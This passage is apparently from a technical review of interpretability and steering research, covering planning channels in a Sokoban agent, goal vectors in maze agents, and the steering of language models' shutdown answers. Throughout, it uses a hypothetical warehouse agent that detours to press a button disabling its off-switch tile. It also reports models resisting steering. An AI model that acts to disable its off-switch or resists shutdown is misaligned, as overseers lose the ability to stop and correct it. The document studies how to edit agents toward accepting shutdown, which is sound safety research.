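The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. They added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step, and a direction vector to the first square of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

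Edits to the third layer worked in 98.8% of the levels about the agent's own path and in 80.6% of the levels about a box's path. Vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size, worked in 27.8% and 4.1%. The 27.8% baseline has a standard deviation of 37.9 points across five probes, so at least one random vector must have worked in most of the levels. Perhaps almost any disturbance can push the agent off a short path. The box result is therefore more convincing, despite its lower success rate.

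When the researchers left out the "never" vectors, success fell much more for the agent's path than for box paths. They suggest that the network plans the agent's path largely by avoiding squares it has marked "never". An agent that planned around an interruption tile might mark that tile the same way.

Edits can also improve the agent's play, which is hard to explain as damage to the network. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a corridor trap like the one described above, none of which the agent could solve without thinking time. They then added a single direction vector at the corridor's entrance, as if the network had already extended its route that far, and the agent solved levels it otherwise failed.

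Taufeeque and colleagues set a harder test. They used difficult standard levels and edited only the square of the relevant box or agent, trying to change the very next move. Their edit raises the probe's reading to a chosen level α and does nothing if the reading is already that high:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h).$$

Here p is the probe's weight vector and h the activations. The researchers also set the readings for the other directions to zero. Edits to a box's direction worked 49.3% of the time on average. Edits seemed to fail more often when the push would obviously ruin the level, so they also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked, which was 82.5%. For the agent's own direction, the figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%.

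The difference from 98.8% probably comes from how the tests were set up. Bush and colleagues edited an entire route, at every step, in levels where both routes led to a solution. After a one-square edit, the activations for the rest of the board still encode the old plan, and Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that this contradiction causes many of their edits to fail.

When the edits stopped, the network usually went back to a better plan of its own. In the warehouse, a researcher could likewise add "never" at the button and "left" at the mouth of the corridor, and the agent might well walk into the corridor. But whatever made the button attractive would still be in the network, so the agent would head for the button again once the edits stopped. Making the agent indifferent to the button requires changing what the network computes the plan from.

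### Predictive and causal representations

A probe's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether an edit based on it would work. The table compares accuracy and edit success for probes from the 2024 study. Its last column gives the success rate of a later method that edits individual channels without using probes.

| What the probe predicts | Probe's F1 score (%) | Edits using the probe (%) | Edits to channels (%) |
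|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box moves | 86.4 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| Direction of agent moves | 72.3 | 20.7 | 53.2 |
| Which box moves next | 74.2 | 15.1 | – |

The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction, but edits based on the next-box probe rarely change which box the agent pushes.

The channel method comes from *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). A *channel* is one of the 32 numbers that a layer stores per square, viewed across the whole board, so the three layers have 96 channels. The researchers examined all 96 and found that 59 are *path channels*, which hold planned routes. A typical one is high on the squares from which a box will later move right. Of the rest, eight pass on the agent's next action, eight mostly mark where the targets are, and 21 have no clear meaning.

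Short-term path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term ones cover the steps from about 10 to 50. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second move until the first is over. The second move then passes to a short-term channel.

To check the labels, the researchers erased the state that chosen channels carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current picture. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing random sets of 37 path channels, to match the size of the smaller group, lowered it by 41.3%. The plan therefore depends mostly on the path channels, although the others also contribute.

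Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' weaker results to the fact that a probe learns to use any activation that correlates with its label, including channels that accompany the plan but don't drive the action. Part of an edit along the probe's direction therefore changes channels that don't drive the action. For boxes, the two methods' margins of error overlap, so the advantage of editing channels may be due to chance. The difference is large for the agent's moves, but editing the channels still worked only about half the time, partly because the agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

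A probe for "the interruption tile is active" could have the same flaw. It might read the tile's state from several channels when only one of them affects the route. If steering along the probe's direction then failed to change the agent's behaviour, the researcher should check the individual channels before concluding that the network doesn't use the tile's state.

### How the network builds a route

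The plan is stored in individual channels, so Taufeeque and colleagues could examine the weights between those channels directly. They found that the network starts routes at both ends. Its first weights respond to boxes, targets and the agent, and activate path channels on the squares next to them.

*Plan extension kernels* then lengthen the routes. A kernel is a small grid of weights that determines how a square's neighbours affect it. The kernels for a "right" channel copy its activation to the next square along, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Other kernels let a route turn by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. These turning kernels are weaker, so a route normally continues straight until something blocks it.

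When a route reaches a wall, the activation there becomes strongly negative. The same kernels that extend routes then carry the negative value back along the squares already covered, which erases the dead end and lets an alternative route grow.

The researchers tested this in a level where the network first extends a route into a wall and then retracts it. When they forced the negative activations at the wall to be positive, the network no longer retracted the route, and its plan went through the wall. They repeated the edit on transitions, taken from 512 levels, in which a route had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. The edit preserved the route in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term channels, where negative values also have other uses.

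When two routes for the same box compete, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the square where the routes split, until only the strongest stays active. The researchers call this mechanism *winner-takes-all*. In a level with two equally good routes, one soon faded, but both stayed active when the researchers removed the weights between the two channels.

The 2024 study had tentatively concluded that the network does not search by comparing several plans, because probes found no separate value for each plan. The later results weaken that conclusion, since the network represents several partial routes at once and selects one. But it doesn't seem to choose by adding up rewards. In one experiment, the researchers gave it two unfinished routes, 13 and 7 squares long in total, each with two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer one. It normally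 chooses shorter routes because they connect sooner, an advantage the shorter route didn't have here.

The researchers found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points. They still cannot say when the network switches from one box to another, and moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

### What reward alone produced

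These experiments show that a network trained only on reward can contain parts of a world model as well as a plan that researchers can read and edit. The extension kernels encode where a move leads, and the negative activations encode that a move into a wall is impossible. Forcing those activations to be positive made the network falsely represent one wall as passable, and its plan changed accordingly. Of the edits to this network, this one is closest to edit A, which makes the planner treat the interruption tile as harmless.

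Researchers can also edit the kernels. The original network solves zig-zag levels only up to 15 by 15 squares, because the activations fade along longer routes. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 let it solve such levels up to 25 by 25. Bush and colleagues had to repeat their edits at every step, but a change to the weights lasts and applies to every level.

However, these results all concern the agent's own moves, the boxes it pushes and fixed obstacles. Sokoban has no outside party. Episodes end at a time limit, which Bush and colleagues set at random between 115 and 120 steps, but the agent can't see the limit approaching on the board or postpone it.

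The thinking steps are technically interruptions, since an outside program replaces the agent's actions. But they came after training, so the network had no chance to learn to predict them. They also help the network, so we cannot learn from them how a network represents an interruption that reduces its reward.

Bush and colleagues came closer to an off-switch in a preliminary experiment with Mini PacMan, a maze game in which ghosts chase the agent. The episode ends if a ghost catches the agent, but eating a "power pill" makes the ghosts flee for 20 turns, so the pill temporarily disables something that would end the episode. They trained a DRC on the game and could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, but they did not probe for representations of being caught or of the pill's effect. Even a planned route to a pill could be a plan to score points rather than to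 avoid being caught, because the agent earns 2 points for eating a pill and 5 for each ghost it then catches. An experiment with pills that earn nothing and ghosts the agent can't eat would be more informative.

### An interruption tile as an obstacle

Suppose someone trained a DRC on many warehouse layouts, with interruptions counting as lost reward. Its simplest way to represent the tile might be to reuse its code for walls. The tile's picture would produce a negative activation in the path channels, and the network would erase any route across it. Once the agent pressed the button, the tile would vanish from the picture and the route would reappear. Bush and colleagues saw something similar when they removed a wall partway through a level, although the network sometimes failed to detect the new route.

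This code alone would not send the agent to the button. In the original warehouse, the corridor is the only way to the goal, so an agent that treated the tile as a wall would have no route. The network would also have to treat the button as a target whenever the tile is present. Together, the two rules produce the best behaviour, a detour worth 37 points, without any representation of what the button does.

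Such a code falls well short of a mechanism model, the fourth of the five candidates described earlier. A wall-like activation treats the tile as impassable, although the tile lets the agent through half the time. The activation would be the same for lava, so it doesn't represent the loss of control. If someone cut the button's wire, the network would still encode the tile as a wall and the button as a target, so the agent would keep making useless trips to the button. The code also needn't contain how much reward the agent loses by being stuck. The network's value output would reflect that loss, but it doesn't choose actions after training.

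To tell the difference, the researcher could decode the whole planned route from the path channels before the agent moves. If the network relies on the wall code, the route should end at the button, and the part through the corridor should appear only after the tile has vanished from the picture. If the network represents what the button does, the route could continue from the button through the tile to the goal from the start. If the wire is cut, that continuation should disappear.

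Sokoban gives some reason to think a DRC could learn the second kind of plan. In the corridor levels, the decoded plan eventually has the agent push the box at the entrance aside and continue into the corridor, so the network can plan a route that its own action will open. But a pushed box moves only to the neighbouring square, an effect that small kernels can represent, whereas a button can disable a tile on the other side of the warehouse. Information can travel that far in the DRC because each layer also receives averages and maxima taken over the whole board, but nobody has found the network using them to represent the effect of a distant object.

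It is also unclear whether the plan depends on the agent being able to carry it out. When Bush and colleagues removed the agent from levels, their network still planned routes from boxes to targets, although in some levels it later dropped the plan for unknown reasons. A warehouse network might likewise keep representing a complete route to the goal while the tile holds the agent in place. If the route faded as soon as the agent was held, whether by the tile or by a different device, that would be evidence that the network represents the loss of control.

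If the network did use the wall code, making the activation at the tile positive would probably send the agent straight down the corridor. The edit would look like a complete success in the original warehouse, but it would cover only interruptions that happen at a visible square, not an operator stopping the agent by radio. The network might also still treat the button as a target. A permanent version would have to change the weights that turn the tile's picture into a negative activation. If those weights also handled walls, the agent would plan routes through walls.

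## Steering and editing goals, memories and shutdown responses

The Sokoban experiments changed an agent's route. Other researchers have tried to change an agent's goal, what it remembers, or how it answers questions about being shut down. Someone editing an off-switch representation would use the same methods. The results range from redirecting a maze network by changing one activation to barely changing a language model's answers about shutdown.

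### Three ways to edit a network

The most common method, introduced earlier, adds a *difference vector* v, the average difference in activations between paired inputs, such as a warehouse with the interruption tile disabled and the same one with it active:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The strength α is often 1. The shift is the same in every state, so it can push an activation outside its usual range. Suppose one activation is +1 when the tile is active and −1 when it is disabled. The vector's entry for this activation is −2, so steering turns +1 into −1, as intended. But if the tile is already disabled, steering turns −1 into −3, a value the network may never have produced in training.

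*Overwriting* avoids this by setting the activation to −1 in both cases, but the researcher has to know which activations to overwrite and which values to use.

Both methods need extra code that changes the activations on every run. *Editing weights* makes the change part of the network. It overlaps with the other methods, because adding one fixed vector on every run is the same as changing the constants that a layer adds to its output. But a weight edit can also change how the network responds to an interruption tile without changing how it responds to an empty floor.

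### Moving the target in a maze

In an early example, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) edited a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, and it chooses moves without an outer search. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area in the top right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards that corner.

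A simple classifier using three distances in the maze predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always answering yes. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after the researchers accounted for the walking distance. A planner that only counted steps would not use the straight-line distance, so the agent's behavior looks more like attraction to nearby cheese than a comparison of routes.

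About halfway through the network, a layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze and checked the most likely move at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels mainly carry the cheese's position, along with a little other information.

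A much smaller edit also worked. The researchers set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5, and the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they took the probabilities of the n moves on the direct path to the chosen square and calculated their geometric mean:

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right)^{1/n}.$$

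In 13 × 13 mazes, the average probability per move was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. If every move had these probabilities, the agent would follow a ten-step path without a wrong turn 1.3% and 2.6% of the time, respectively. It could still arrive after a detour, but the edits clearly gave only partial control. The agent was harder to steer to squares far from its usual path to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

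They also computed a *cheese vector*, the activations at the start of a maze with the cheese present minus those with it removed. In 100 test mazes, subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and the agent often behaved as if the cheese were not there. Adding the vector had no effect, perhaps because the network had already registered the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

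A researcher could compute a tile vector for the warehouse in the same way and subtract it. If the network then behaved as if the corridor held no tile, the agent would value the direct route at 43 and take it. The edit could also succeed on an agent with only an avoidance reflex, because it removes the cue that triggers the reflex, so success would not show that the agent had a model of how the interruption works.

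The vector might also fail in a new layout. In a network like this one, the tile's signal appears at the tile's position on the map. Suppose the tile is in a different cell in each of N training layouts, and the N difference vectors are equally long and perpendicular. The cosine similarity between their average and any one of them (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular) is 1/√N, or 0.2 with 25 layouts. The average vector also contains 1/25 of the required change at any one cell. Raising α to 25 would make the full change at that cell, but also at 24 cells that have no tile. It would be better to compute the change at the tile's cell and apply it wherever the tile is in the new layout.

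### Several targets in the same channels

The warehouse agent has two targets, the button and then the goal. Researchers later studied Heist, a maze game with a similar sequence of targets, in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key to open locks on the way to a gem. They trained a network with five convolutional layers for about 800 million steps.

They found that the same channels responded to all four objects, and that the average activation depended on which object was present. As the agent walked through a simple maze, the activation curves for different objects rose and fell almost together, with average correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in two of the layers.

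The researchers then added the same number to every activation in a layer. Their test maze had no locks and one object in each of its four arms. Without the edit, the agent collected the blue key first in 93% of trials. Adding 4.8 in the fourth layer sent it to the green key first in 94%, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52%. But in the second layer, adding 0.3 sent it to the red key in 75%. The right number was hard to predict without trying many, but this crude method redirected the agent far more precisely than the difference vectors they tried.

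The researchers propose that strongly negative activations mark places the agent still has to visit. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects during an episode. Raising all the activations therefore imitates a later stage of the game. When the researchers instead set the activations to zero in three arms of the maze, the agent always went to the fourth, although nothing blocked the other three. This is better evidence about the mechanism than edits that need extreme values, because zero is within the network's normal range.

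If a warehouse network worked like this, an edit might cause its later layers to treat the first errand as already done. The agent would skip the button and walk into the corridor, as the researcher wanted. But in a warehouse where it needed a key to reach the goal, it might skip the key too and end up at a locked door. So the test layouts should include errands unrelated to the off-switch.

### Looking for a goal to change

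Other researchers looked for a general goal representation in an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters, tasks that should reward planning ahead. The researchers trained a transformer with about 5 million parameters for a billion steps, again without a search program.

Linear probes predicted the agent's next achievement and the next item it would gather or make, but probes on the raw observation did about as well, because what the agent carries and sees often shows what it should do next. Steering with the probes' vectors didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

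The researchers had more success editing the weights. They trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on a different reward, such as points only for killing cows, while penalising changes to the weights. Then they copied the weights that had changed most back into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the retrained one on the new reward. The weights for hunting zombies and for hunting skeletons overlapped a lot. When the researchers copied the weights for two goals at once, the agent usually pursued both.

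They interpret these results as evidence of partly retargetable reflexes. The agent seemed to have separate habits that an edit could strengthen, and they found no planning process that could be given any goal. They also had to train an agent on each new goal before they could find the weights for that goal.

The same procedure might make a warehouse agent ignore its off-switch. A researcher could retrain a copy in warehouses where the tile never stops any agent, then transfer the weights that changed most to the original. These weights might encode that the tile is harmless, or they might only suppress walking to the button. The researcher couldn't tell which from the number of weights transferred.

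### Memory circuits in DreamerV3

DreamerV3 is closer to the planners of interest, since it learns a world model and trains its behaviour on imagined sequences. In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) looked for the parts of the agent that store memories and act on them. Sobotka used a differentiable extraction method to find small subnetworks, or *circuits*, that kept full task performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters. The circuits appeared early in training, and masking out (removing) all parameters outside them improved agents that had not finished training.

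Sobotka then used the circuits to choose which parts of the model to edit, and edited them using gradient descent, which adjusts parameters in small steps towards a desired result. The edits changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average.

An agent needs memory to track its off-switch when it can't see the switch's state. If the tile looked the same before and after the button press, the agent would have to remember pressing the button. Editing that memory could make it act as if the tile were already disabled. Among the results on trained agents, this result is the most encouraging for such an edit because it reports reliable changes in an agent with a learned world model.

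Still, an edit that targets behaviour can succeed without correcting the agent's predictions. DreamerV3 chooses actions with its policy network, so an edit could change the action while the world model still predicted that the tile would hold the agent. The small circuits are enough for the task, but the other 99.84% of parameters could contain further copies of the same information, so identifying the circuits doesn't establish whether an edit has corrected the predictions. A researcher would need to have the edited model simulate stepping onto the tile and check whether it now predicts that the agent walks off again.

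### Retargeting the search

These attempts to redirect agents bear on a broader proposal called "retargeting the search", described in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022). It assumes that a capable AI system contains concepts people would recognise and a general search process that can work towards different targets. Researchers would find the system's internal concept for what they want, such as "what the user intends" or "accept correction", then find the search process and directly set that concept as its target.

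This would remove the *inner alignment* problem, in which a system learns to pursue something other than the objective it was trained on. The maze network, which had learned to go to a corner as well as to cheese, is a small example. Wentworth acknowledges that people would still have to choose a good target, and considers the method too fragile for a superintelligence. The edit might also need to be repeated throughout training to keep a partly formed search from pursuing the wrong target.

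A commenter on the proposal objected that efficient search depends on shortcuts specific to the goal. If someone changed the chess engine Stockfish's goal to keeping as many pawns as possible, its judgements about which moves win and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help. Another commenter pointed out that a system might consider only ten plans and pick the best, in which case most of the intelligence would lie in how it came up with them.

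Wentworth replied that a search can generate shortcuts for new goals by dropping constraints. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful guide to any destination. In the warehouse, this kind of shortcut would still work after edit A, which sets the modelled chance of interruption to zero. But a learned value of −25.5 for the cell before the tile would be wrong, because the correct value after the edit is 46. Networks like AlphaZero's and MuZero's rely on learned values, so for them the objection seems stronger than the reply.

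The experiments support only part of the proposal. In the maze and in Heist, researchers could redirect an agent by changing its activations, but only towards places or objects of a kind it already pursued. Nobody showed that either network searches. Researchers who probed the Craftax agent found no goal representation. The Sokoban network does build and compare routes, but the game has no other goal to steer it towards.

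Making an agent indifferent to its off-switch is a smaller task, because the agent keeps its goal and only one prediction has to change. A warehouse agent probably has no concept as broad as "accept correction", and the researcher would not need to find one. They would still have to find every shortcut the agent had learned in training based on the old prediction.

### Steering answers about shutdown

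Direct attempts to steer responses to shutdown have used language models. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (September 2026), Davaripour tested a small model on written scenarios with two possible answers, STOP (accept a shutdown) and KEEP (leave the process running). Half the scenarios are controls that involve no shutdown, and the rest concern the shutdown of either the model itself or another process. Davaripour presented each scenario twice, with the order of the answers reversed.

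The steering direction came from gradients instead of pairs of inputs. If z is the model's score for an answer, the gradient

$$g = \nabla_h\,(z_{\text{KEEP}} - z_{\text{STOP}})$$

shows which small change to the activations would favour KEEP most. Davaripour averaged this gradient over 24 training scenarios, scaled the average to length 1, and pushed the activations at one layer the opposite way:

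$$h' = h - a\,\lVert h \rVert\, v, \qquad a \in \{0.01,\ 0.02,\ 0.05,\ 0.10,\ 0.20\}.$$

A separate classifier first checked whether the text was about a shutdown. If it was and the model gave KEEP a higher probability than STOP, the program tried the five strengths in order. It used the first strength that changed the answer to STOP without moving much probability away from the two valid answers. If none did, it kept the original answer. Davaripour had chosen this rule from 160 candidates using the training data.

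On 192 new scenarios, the classifier detected 72 of the 96 shutdowns. The detected scenarios gave 84 cases in which the model preferred KEEP, and steering changed two (2.4%) to STOP. This raised STOP answers across all shutdown scenarios from 76 to 78 out of 192. In a smaller validation set, steering changed two of 39 cases.

All four changes concerned the model's own shutdown. In each case, the model already answered STOP when the answers appeared in the other order, so its preference for KEEP was probably weak and may have depended more on the order of the answers than on the shutdown.

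None of the 192 answers to control scenarios changed, but the program could have steered at most 16 of them, because the classifier mistook only eight control scenarios for shutdowns. This makes the result less reassuring. Davaripour also notes that the procedure gets several attempts at each answer, so showing that the direction itself matters would require a baseline with the same number of attempts. Without that baseline, two changes in 84 cases are very weak evidence that the direction has an effect.

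### When steering vectors fail

Failures are also common with ordinary difference vectors. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested them on Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of questions about different behaviours, including a "survival-instinct" set and two about accepting changes to the model's goals. Each vector came from 250 pairs of answers. On average, steering moved the model towards the intended behaviour, but it made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions, a share that varied from 3% to 50% between sets.

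Steering worked better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. It also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. Braun measured this separation by the distance between the two averages relative to the spread:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}.$$

A researcher could check both properties for a tile vector before running the agent. Low agreement between the differences would suggest that the vector is a poor average of several unrelated changes, as in the example with 25 layouts.

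Some steering failures depend on the input. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted failed attempts by their activations and found that the largest group, between 30% and 90% of failures, started on the wrong side of the steering direction. The paper takes this to mean that the model did not encode the concept for those inputs. In another 10% to 27% of failures, the network was so sensitive to small disturbances that steering had almost no consistent effect.

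A model can also recover while it is still being steered. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Llama and Gemma models, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off a steered answer, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. It did this at a rate of only 3.8%, and smaller models did it less often. An agent that acts over many steps would have more opportunities to counteract an edit.

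Some evidence is positive. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) lists corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, as a behaviour that steering reliably changes. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) found a stronger effect when steering models *away* from corrigibility, because they were highly corrigible without steering. A small effect when steering towards accepting shutdown may therefore mean only that the model already tended to accept it.

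*OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) steered two models with vectors for corrigibility and survival instinct. The vectors shifted the answers to multiple-choice questions as intended, but also made the models comply with more harmful requests. The corrigibility vector raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of compliance with such requests from 28.7% to 45.0%. The researchers largely removed this side effect by optimising a new vector so that the model behaved as it did with the old vector on harmless requests and as it did without steering on harmful ones. For a planner, the equivalent precaution would be to make the steered agent match the original in every layout without an off-switch.

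### Why a changed answer is not enough

A gradient like Davaripour's exists for any two answers whose scores depend on the activations, such as "tea" and "coffee". Moving the activations against it lowers one score relative to the other, at least for small steps, whether or not the model represents anything about shutdown. In the warehouse, the same method would find the direction that makes "walk to the button" less likely than "enter the corridor". Steering along that direction could send an agent with only a reflex into the corridor, even if the corridor were full of lava.

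A related problem with difference vectors is that very different ones can have the same effect. Braun wrote the training questions in seven ways and got vectors with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they worked about equally well on average. Aravindan and colleagues cite a finding of more than 800 perpendicular vectors that each made a language model write code. At most a few of those can be *the* model's representation of writing code. Similarly, a vector that makes an agent accept its off-switch could be one of many, most of them unrelated to how the agent predicts an interruption.

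The language-model experiments also differ from the warehouse in that Davaripour measured which answer the model preferred, with no process running that the model could have protected. A planner's preference about its off-switch comes from comparing predicted consequences. To show that an edit changed the internal model that makes those predictions, a researcher has to test situations in which changing the prediction and changing the preference lead to different actions.

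### A pass mark for the warehouse

The researcher should choose the vector, layer and strength on one set of layouts, then keep them fixed while testing the agent on layouts it has never seen. When the corridor contains an active tile, the steered agent should walk straight in. Its average reward will then fall from 37 to −28.5, because the tile still stops it half the time. To check that the agent still solves the task, the researcher should look at episodes in which the tile doesn't stop it, where its reward should rise from 37 to 43.

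The agent should also still avoid lava. In the lava warehouse described earlier, the direct route and the detour have the same values as in the original, and the button drains the lava, so the steered agent should keep pressing it. Two more layouts catch other faulty edits. One has a locked door whose key the agent must fetch, and the other has a longer corridor with no tile. The table shows what several edits would probably do.

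| What the edit changes | New layout with a tile | Lava that the button drains | Locked door | Longer corridor available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted interruption | Walks straight in | Presses the button | Fetches the key | Walks straight in |
| Attraction to the button | Walks straight in | Walks into the lava | Fetches the key | Takes the longer corridor |
| All predictions of large losses | Walks straight in | Walks into the lava | Fetches the key | Walks straight in |
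| Sense that the first errand is done | Walks straight in | Walks into the lava | Skips the key | Walks straight in |

Every edit passes in the first column, which is the test a researcher would be most likely to run.

A random vector of equal size should not have the same effect as the real one. One random vector is too few to test this, because in Sokoban some redirected the agent's path and others did not. If the researcher tries 99, a real vector that was no better than random would outperform them all only one time in a hundred. Random vectors may still be too weak a comparison, because many of them barely affect the output. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds two stricter controls. One computes the vector in the usual way after shuffling the labels, and the other uses vectors that disturb the output on unrelated inputs as much as the real one does. In the warehouse, those inputs could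 be layouts with no tile or button.

An edit could pass all of these tests just by preventing the network from detecting the tile's appearance. It would then not change how the agent responds to an off-switch that looks different. To check for this, the researcher should train the agent from the start on two devices, such as the tile and a light beam that also holds the robot in place, but compute the edit only from layouts with the tile. If the steered agent also walks through the beam, the edit has probably changed something the network represents about both devices, such as a prediction that the agent's moves will stop working.

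## How an outer tree search can undo or weaken an edit

The maze, Craftax and DreamerV3 agents take each action directly from a network's output, so an edit that changes the output changes what the agent does. AlphaZero and MuZero run a tree search on top of the network, and the search can select a different action from the one the network would select on its own. An edit that makes the network ignore the off-switch when it runs alone may therefore fail when the search is added.

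Even a small search can greatly change how well a network plays. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), an attacking program was trained against a strong Go network that played without search, and it won all 160 of their games. When the network searched with 8 simulations per move, the attacker won only 15.3%. A version of the attacker that accounted for the search won 87.8% of games against 8 simulations but 8% against 16, and the attack stopped working at 32. The search had corrected a flaw in the network, and a search could undo a deliberate edit in the same way.

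### How the search chooses what to try

Each simulation starts from the current state and takes one imagined action after another until it reaches a state that is not yet in the tree. At every state along the way, the program picks the action a with the highest score:

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}.$$

Here Q(a) is the average value that earlier simulations found after taking a, and P(a) is the policy prior. n(a) is the number of earlier simulations that took a from this state, and N is the sum of n(a) over all actions. c sets the weight of the prior. In MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues let c grow from 1.25, but it rises by only 0.04 over 800 simulations, so we can treat it as fixed. MuZero also rescales Q to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree. An untried action starts with a Q of 0.

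The second term is a bonus for actions with a high prior or few visits. For an untried action it grows with √N, so the search eventually tries every action whose prior is above 0. After the simulations, the agent picks the most visited action or samples one in proportion to visit counts.

### An edited prior in a small and a large search

Suppose the agent can either disable the switch, which is worth 0.7, or go straight, which is worth 0.3. The unedited network gives disabling a prior of 0.95. An edit cuts this to 0.05 and leaves 0.95 for going straight, but doesn't change any values.

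At the very first simulation both scores are 0, and we can assume that the tie goes to the action with the higher prior. The search then keeps going straight. After 54 simulations the scores are

disable: 0 + 1.25 × 0.05 × √54 ≈ 0.4593

go straight: 0.3 + 1.25 × 0.95 × √54 / 55 ≈ 0.4587.

So the search first tries disabling in the 55th simulation. That simulation returns 0.7, which raises the score of disabling to about 0.93, and the search keeps choosing that action for the next few hundred simulations. By the 109th simulation, disabling has the most visits. After 800 simulations, it has 717 visits, about 90% of the total.

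MuZero used 50 simulations per move in Atari games and 800 in board games. The edit holds perfectly with 50 simulations, because the search never tries disabling the off-switch, but has almost no effect with 800. A researcher who tested the edit only with the smaller search would conclude that it worked.

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, explain why the prior loses its influence. They show that the shares of visits approximate the policy y that maximises

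$$\sum_a Q(a)\,y(a) - \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(P, y), \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{A+N}.$$

The term KL(P, y) measures how far y departs from the prior, and A is the number of actions. The penalty's weight λ falls roughly as 1/√N. With two actions, λ is 0.17 after 50 simulations and 0.044 after 800, so a larger search relies more on the values it has found.

A stronger edit to the prior only delays the problem. With a prior of 0.01, the search first tries disabling at the 762nd simulation. A prior of exactly 0 would stop the search from ever trying it, much as MuZero already excludes illegal moves at the start of its search. But the agent would still have a reason to avoid the tile in other ways, as it would under edit B, which makes the button seem useless.

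The number of simulations an edit survives also depends on the search program. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes Gumbel AlphaZero, a variant designed for small searches. It picks several candidate actions at the start, using the prior and random noise, and drops the weaker ones in rounds. With two or more candidates, it would try both options in the example almost immediately.

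### Editing the values and the dynamics

An edit can change what a large search decides only if it changes the values the search finds. Suppose going straight is worth 0.75 if nobody interrupts the agent and 0 if someone does, and interruptions happen 60% of the time. The average is then 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, as before. Edit A, which sets the modelled chance of interruption to zero, should raise the average to 0.75, slightly above the 0.7 for disabling the off-switch.

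Simulations that stop before the tile rely on the network's value estimates, while those that continue past it also rely on the predicted dynamics. Let s be the share of simulations down the corridor that continue past the tile.

An edit to the value estimates before the tile raises them from 0.3 to 0.75 but leaves the predicted dynamics alone. The search then finds an average of

0.75(1 − s) + 0.3s = 0.75 − 0.45s,

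which drops below 0.7 once more than a ninth of the simulations pass the tile. Larger searches usually look further ahead, so this edit could also work in a small search and fail in a large one.

An edit to the dynamics alone has the opposite weakness. Simulations that pass the tile now return 0.75, but those that stop before it still return 0.3. The average is 0.3 + 0.45s, where s is the fraction of simulations that pass the tile, so going straight looks better than disabling only if s is above 8/9. If s is one half, either edit gives an average of 0.525. Disabling would then get about 612 of 800 visits, even with the edited prior.

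The table shows what happens when a researcher edits both the values and the dynamics, with and without the edit to the prior.

| What the edit changes | Prior of disabling | Value found for going straight | Visits to disabling, of 50 | Visits to disabling, of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.3 | 50 | 797 |
| Prior | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0 | 717 |
| Values and dynamics | 0.95 | 0.75 | 50 | 579 |
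| All three | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0 | 19 |

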